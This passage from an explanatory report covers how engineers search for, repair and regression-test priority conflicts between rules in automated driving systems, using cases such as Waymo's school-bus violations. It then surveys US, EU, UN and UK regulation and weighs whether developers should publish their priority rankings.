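Scenario search tries to find priority conflicts by directing tests towards situations likely to cause failures. Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, used it to test two versions of a partial self-driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. The system had four functions: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Any of them could command the brakes or the accelerator, and an integration component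 chose between their commands.

Their program varied the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It scored each simulated drive on how close it came to breaking a safety requirement, whether one function overrode another in a way that might be unsafe, and how much of the integration code ran. It then combined the most promising scenarios to make new ones.

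The search found an average of 5.9 unwanted interactions in one version and 7.2 in the other. IEE's engineers had already built in ways to resolve the conflicts they knew about, and they confirmed that the interactions the search found were real faults they had not known of. Searches designed only to cover the code or only to cause failures found less than half as many. This is the best evidence here that a method finds real priority faults, though the engineers were testing early models of the functions, not a finished car. Four functions make only six pairs, but the same functions can clash in more than one way, so counting pairs understates the problem.

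The researchers went on to repair such faults automatically. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example in which the software checks its rules in order and obeys the first that applies. One rule gives control to the cruise control whenever the car is slower than the car ahead. A later rule gives control to traffic-sign recognition when the car is speeding near a sign. If the car is doing 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone behind a car doing 70, the earlier rule applies, so the software never reaches the later one and the car speeds up. Swapping the two rules fixes the fault.

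The repair program reorders the rules or changes their conditions, then reruns the tests. It addresses the most severe failures first and keeps partial repairs to build on. It repaired two industrial systems, taking an average of five hours for one and eleven for the other. Two simpler search methods succeeded in at most 12 of 20 attempts. Engineers said they could understand the repairs but could not have worked them out unaided. Still, the program only satisfied requirements that people had written. If nobody had included a school bus in the tests, the program would not have checked whether the repaired system protected children getting off one.

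### Testing every release again

A test result applies only to the software version that was tested. Waymo's courtesy rule caused no known harm until the August 2025 release changed the cars' predictions. Regression testing is meant to catch such problems by running the new release through scenes the old one handled, so that engineers can examine every case where the behaviour has changed.

Ordinary road testing would have been a slow way to find the school-bus fault. At the rate of one police citation per 1.2 million miles, a company would have to drive about 3.6 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one. Fifty test cars each driving 200 miles a day would need almost a year. Violations were more common than citations, so testing could have found one sooner, but replaying a few hundred recorded encounters with school buses would take hours and reveal any case where the car moved off when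 it used to stay stopped.

Replay reveals a ranking that has not yet affected the car's behavior only if the new release causes it to take effect. A more direct test overrides the predictor so that the planner treats the other car as being in the way, whether or not it is. With a stopped school bus in the scene, this test would have exposed the ranking before the August release, or before any release. Engineers can also count how many of their tests bring each pair of rules into conflict, since a count of zero means that the pair's ranking is untested.

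Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if a new release caused the violations, the miles Waymo had driven before it were on different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses. Waymo's recall filing supports the premise that a new release was the cause. The earlier miles still have some value because most of the software carries over between releases, but they provide little evidence about a rule that first takes effect in the new release.

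Koopman also asks how anyone can trust a company that reports a fault as fixed, since by his count Waymo had already failed twice with school buses. One answer is for someone outside the company to monitor the cars. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally, which is mainly why so many reports came from there. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars were caught only because a bystander saw them.

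### Designs that do less harm when the ranking is wrong

No search will find every conflict, so engineers also try to limit what a wrong decision can do. Each remedy has a cost.

Keeping an object's history when its label changes, as Uber did after Tempe, can cause errors if the software confuses two objects, such as a pedestrian and the parked bicycle she passes. The software then assigns the pedestrian's history to the bicycle, and the car may brake because the bicycle appears to be moving into the road.

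Graded and reversible actions give a car time to check a doubtful hazard. Suppose a car travelling at 18 metres a second detects one and brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second while it takes more readings. If the hazard is false, the car speeds up again at the same rate and has lost two metres, or about a tenth of a second. If the hazard is real, the car then brakes firmly and stops in a total of 35 metres, compared with 41 if it had spent that second at full speed. Braking firmly at once would have taken 23 metres, so braking gently first is a good choice only while the car still has the extra 12 metres.

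Holding still after contact would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it would also block more lanes. The EU regulation might reduce that blocking, because its definitions let an operator, in the car or remote, ask a car that has made a safety stop to move somewhere better at no more than 6 km/h. The Cruise robotaxi reached twice that speed. Even a low limit would not have protected the pedestrian, though, so the operator would still have to know that nobody was under the car.

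A car can also keep a record of a person its sensors no longer detect. A simple version stores the area where the person could be. For someone walking at 1.5 metres a second, that area has a radius of 4.5 metres after three seconds and 15 metres after ten. The software then removes every part that the sensors show to be empty. If somebody disappears at the front bumper and the ground all round the car is clear, the only place left is under the car. On a street lined with parked vans, the sensors might never clear the whole area, so engineers have to let the record expire or accept that the car will drive very slowly.

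The quickest remedy is to restrict where or when the car may drive. This works before anyone knows the cause, which is why Waymo took its cars off freeways in November 2026, but it doesn't fix the fault. Koopman reports that Waymo refused when the Austin school district asked it to stop driving during school-bus hours. He adds that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' online tracking data to avoid them.

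A reader of Koopman's article objected that robotaxis may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare cases, because they prevent so many other crashes. According to Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about one serious-injury crash for every five million miles. That is a good reason not to ground a whole fleet lightly. But pausing service for a few hours a day in one city would remove only a small share of those miles, so the lost safety benefit is a weak argument against such a pause.

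### What do regulators require?

As of late 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for an ADS. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) notes that in July NHTSA had proposed, but not finalized, adapting two existing standards to automated driving. Developers must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall. Federal oversight therefore depends on finding faults after the cars are on the road. Koopman wants federal tests of whether cars obey the road rules that are most dangerous to break, including those on school buses, red lights and rail crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a car safe, but says the tests would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and make recalls easier to justify.

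Before an automated car can be sold in the EU, its manufacturer must give the approval authority a safety concept, an outline of the software and evidence that the car follows traffic rules. These requirements come from a 2022 regulation, which the Commission has since amended. The regulation defines risk as unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with a human driver in comparable situations. Because the overall level is an average, a car could meet that test with a bad ranking of priorities that matters only once in a million miles.

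On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, listed as UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expected them to take effect in January 2027. The rules will bind the countries that apply them, including EU members and Japan. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a parallel text for a group that includes the United States and China is only a template.

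Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor reviews it, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring its cars and report serious events. This approach suits priority conflicts better than a fixed list of track tests because a reviewer can ask how the developer searched for them, although that depends on the reviewer thinking to ask.

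Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard, that of a careful and competent human driver. Developers did not yet have to meet it, because the government planned to have the full authorisation scheme running in the second half of 2027.

None of these rules appears to require developers to publish their priority order. The EU's list of documents comes closest because it includes an explanation of how the manufacturer determines the system's logic, but it does not explicitly require a ranking, and the explanation goes to the authority rather than the public. In the United States, the public learned that Waymo had ranked courtesy above obeying a stop arm only because the company had to explain a recall.

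### Should developers publish the order?

Censi and colleagues wanted a public discussion, but people cannot discuss a ranking they have never seen. A school-bus driver who read that clearing the way ranked above staying stopped would have spotted the problem at once. Other developers would also learn from a published ranking. Koopman values the NTSB's investigations partly because they reveal lessons that a company would otherwise keep secret.

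Developers have reasons not to publish their priority rankings. A ranking may have taken years of testing to get right, and competitors could copy it. Lawyers could quote it after a crash, which might encourage companies to write something vague. Pranksters could use it to work out how to trap a car, though they can already do that with a traffic cone. Even Censi and colleagues noted that the examples in their paper were not the exact specification nuTonomy used.

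A more serious objection is that the public might learn very little from the list. Two cars with the same order can behave differently if their engineers measure violations differently, and an end-to-end network has no list to publish. Publishing what each car does in a standard set of conflicts, such as a stop arm ahead with an ambulance behind, or a closed lane beside a merging lorry, would probably be more useful. This would work for any design and reveal little of the code. Regulators would have to keep some of the cases secret, or developers would tune their cars to the ones they knew.
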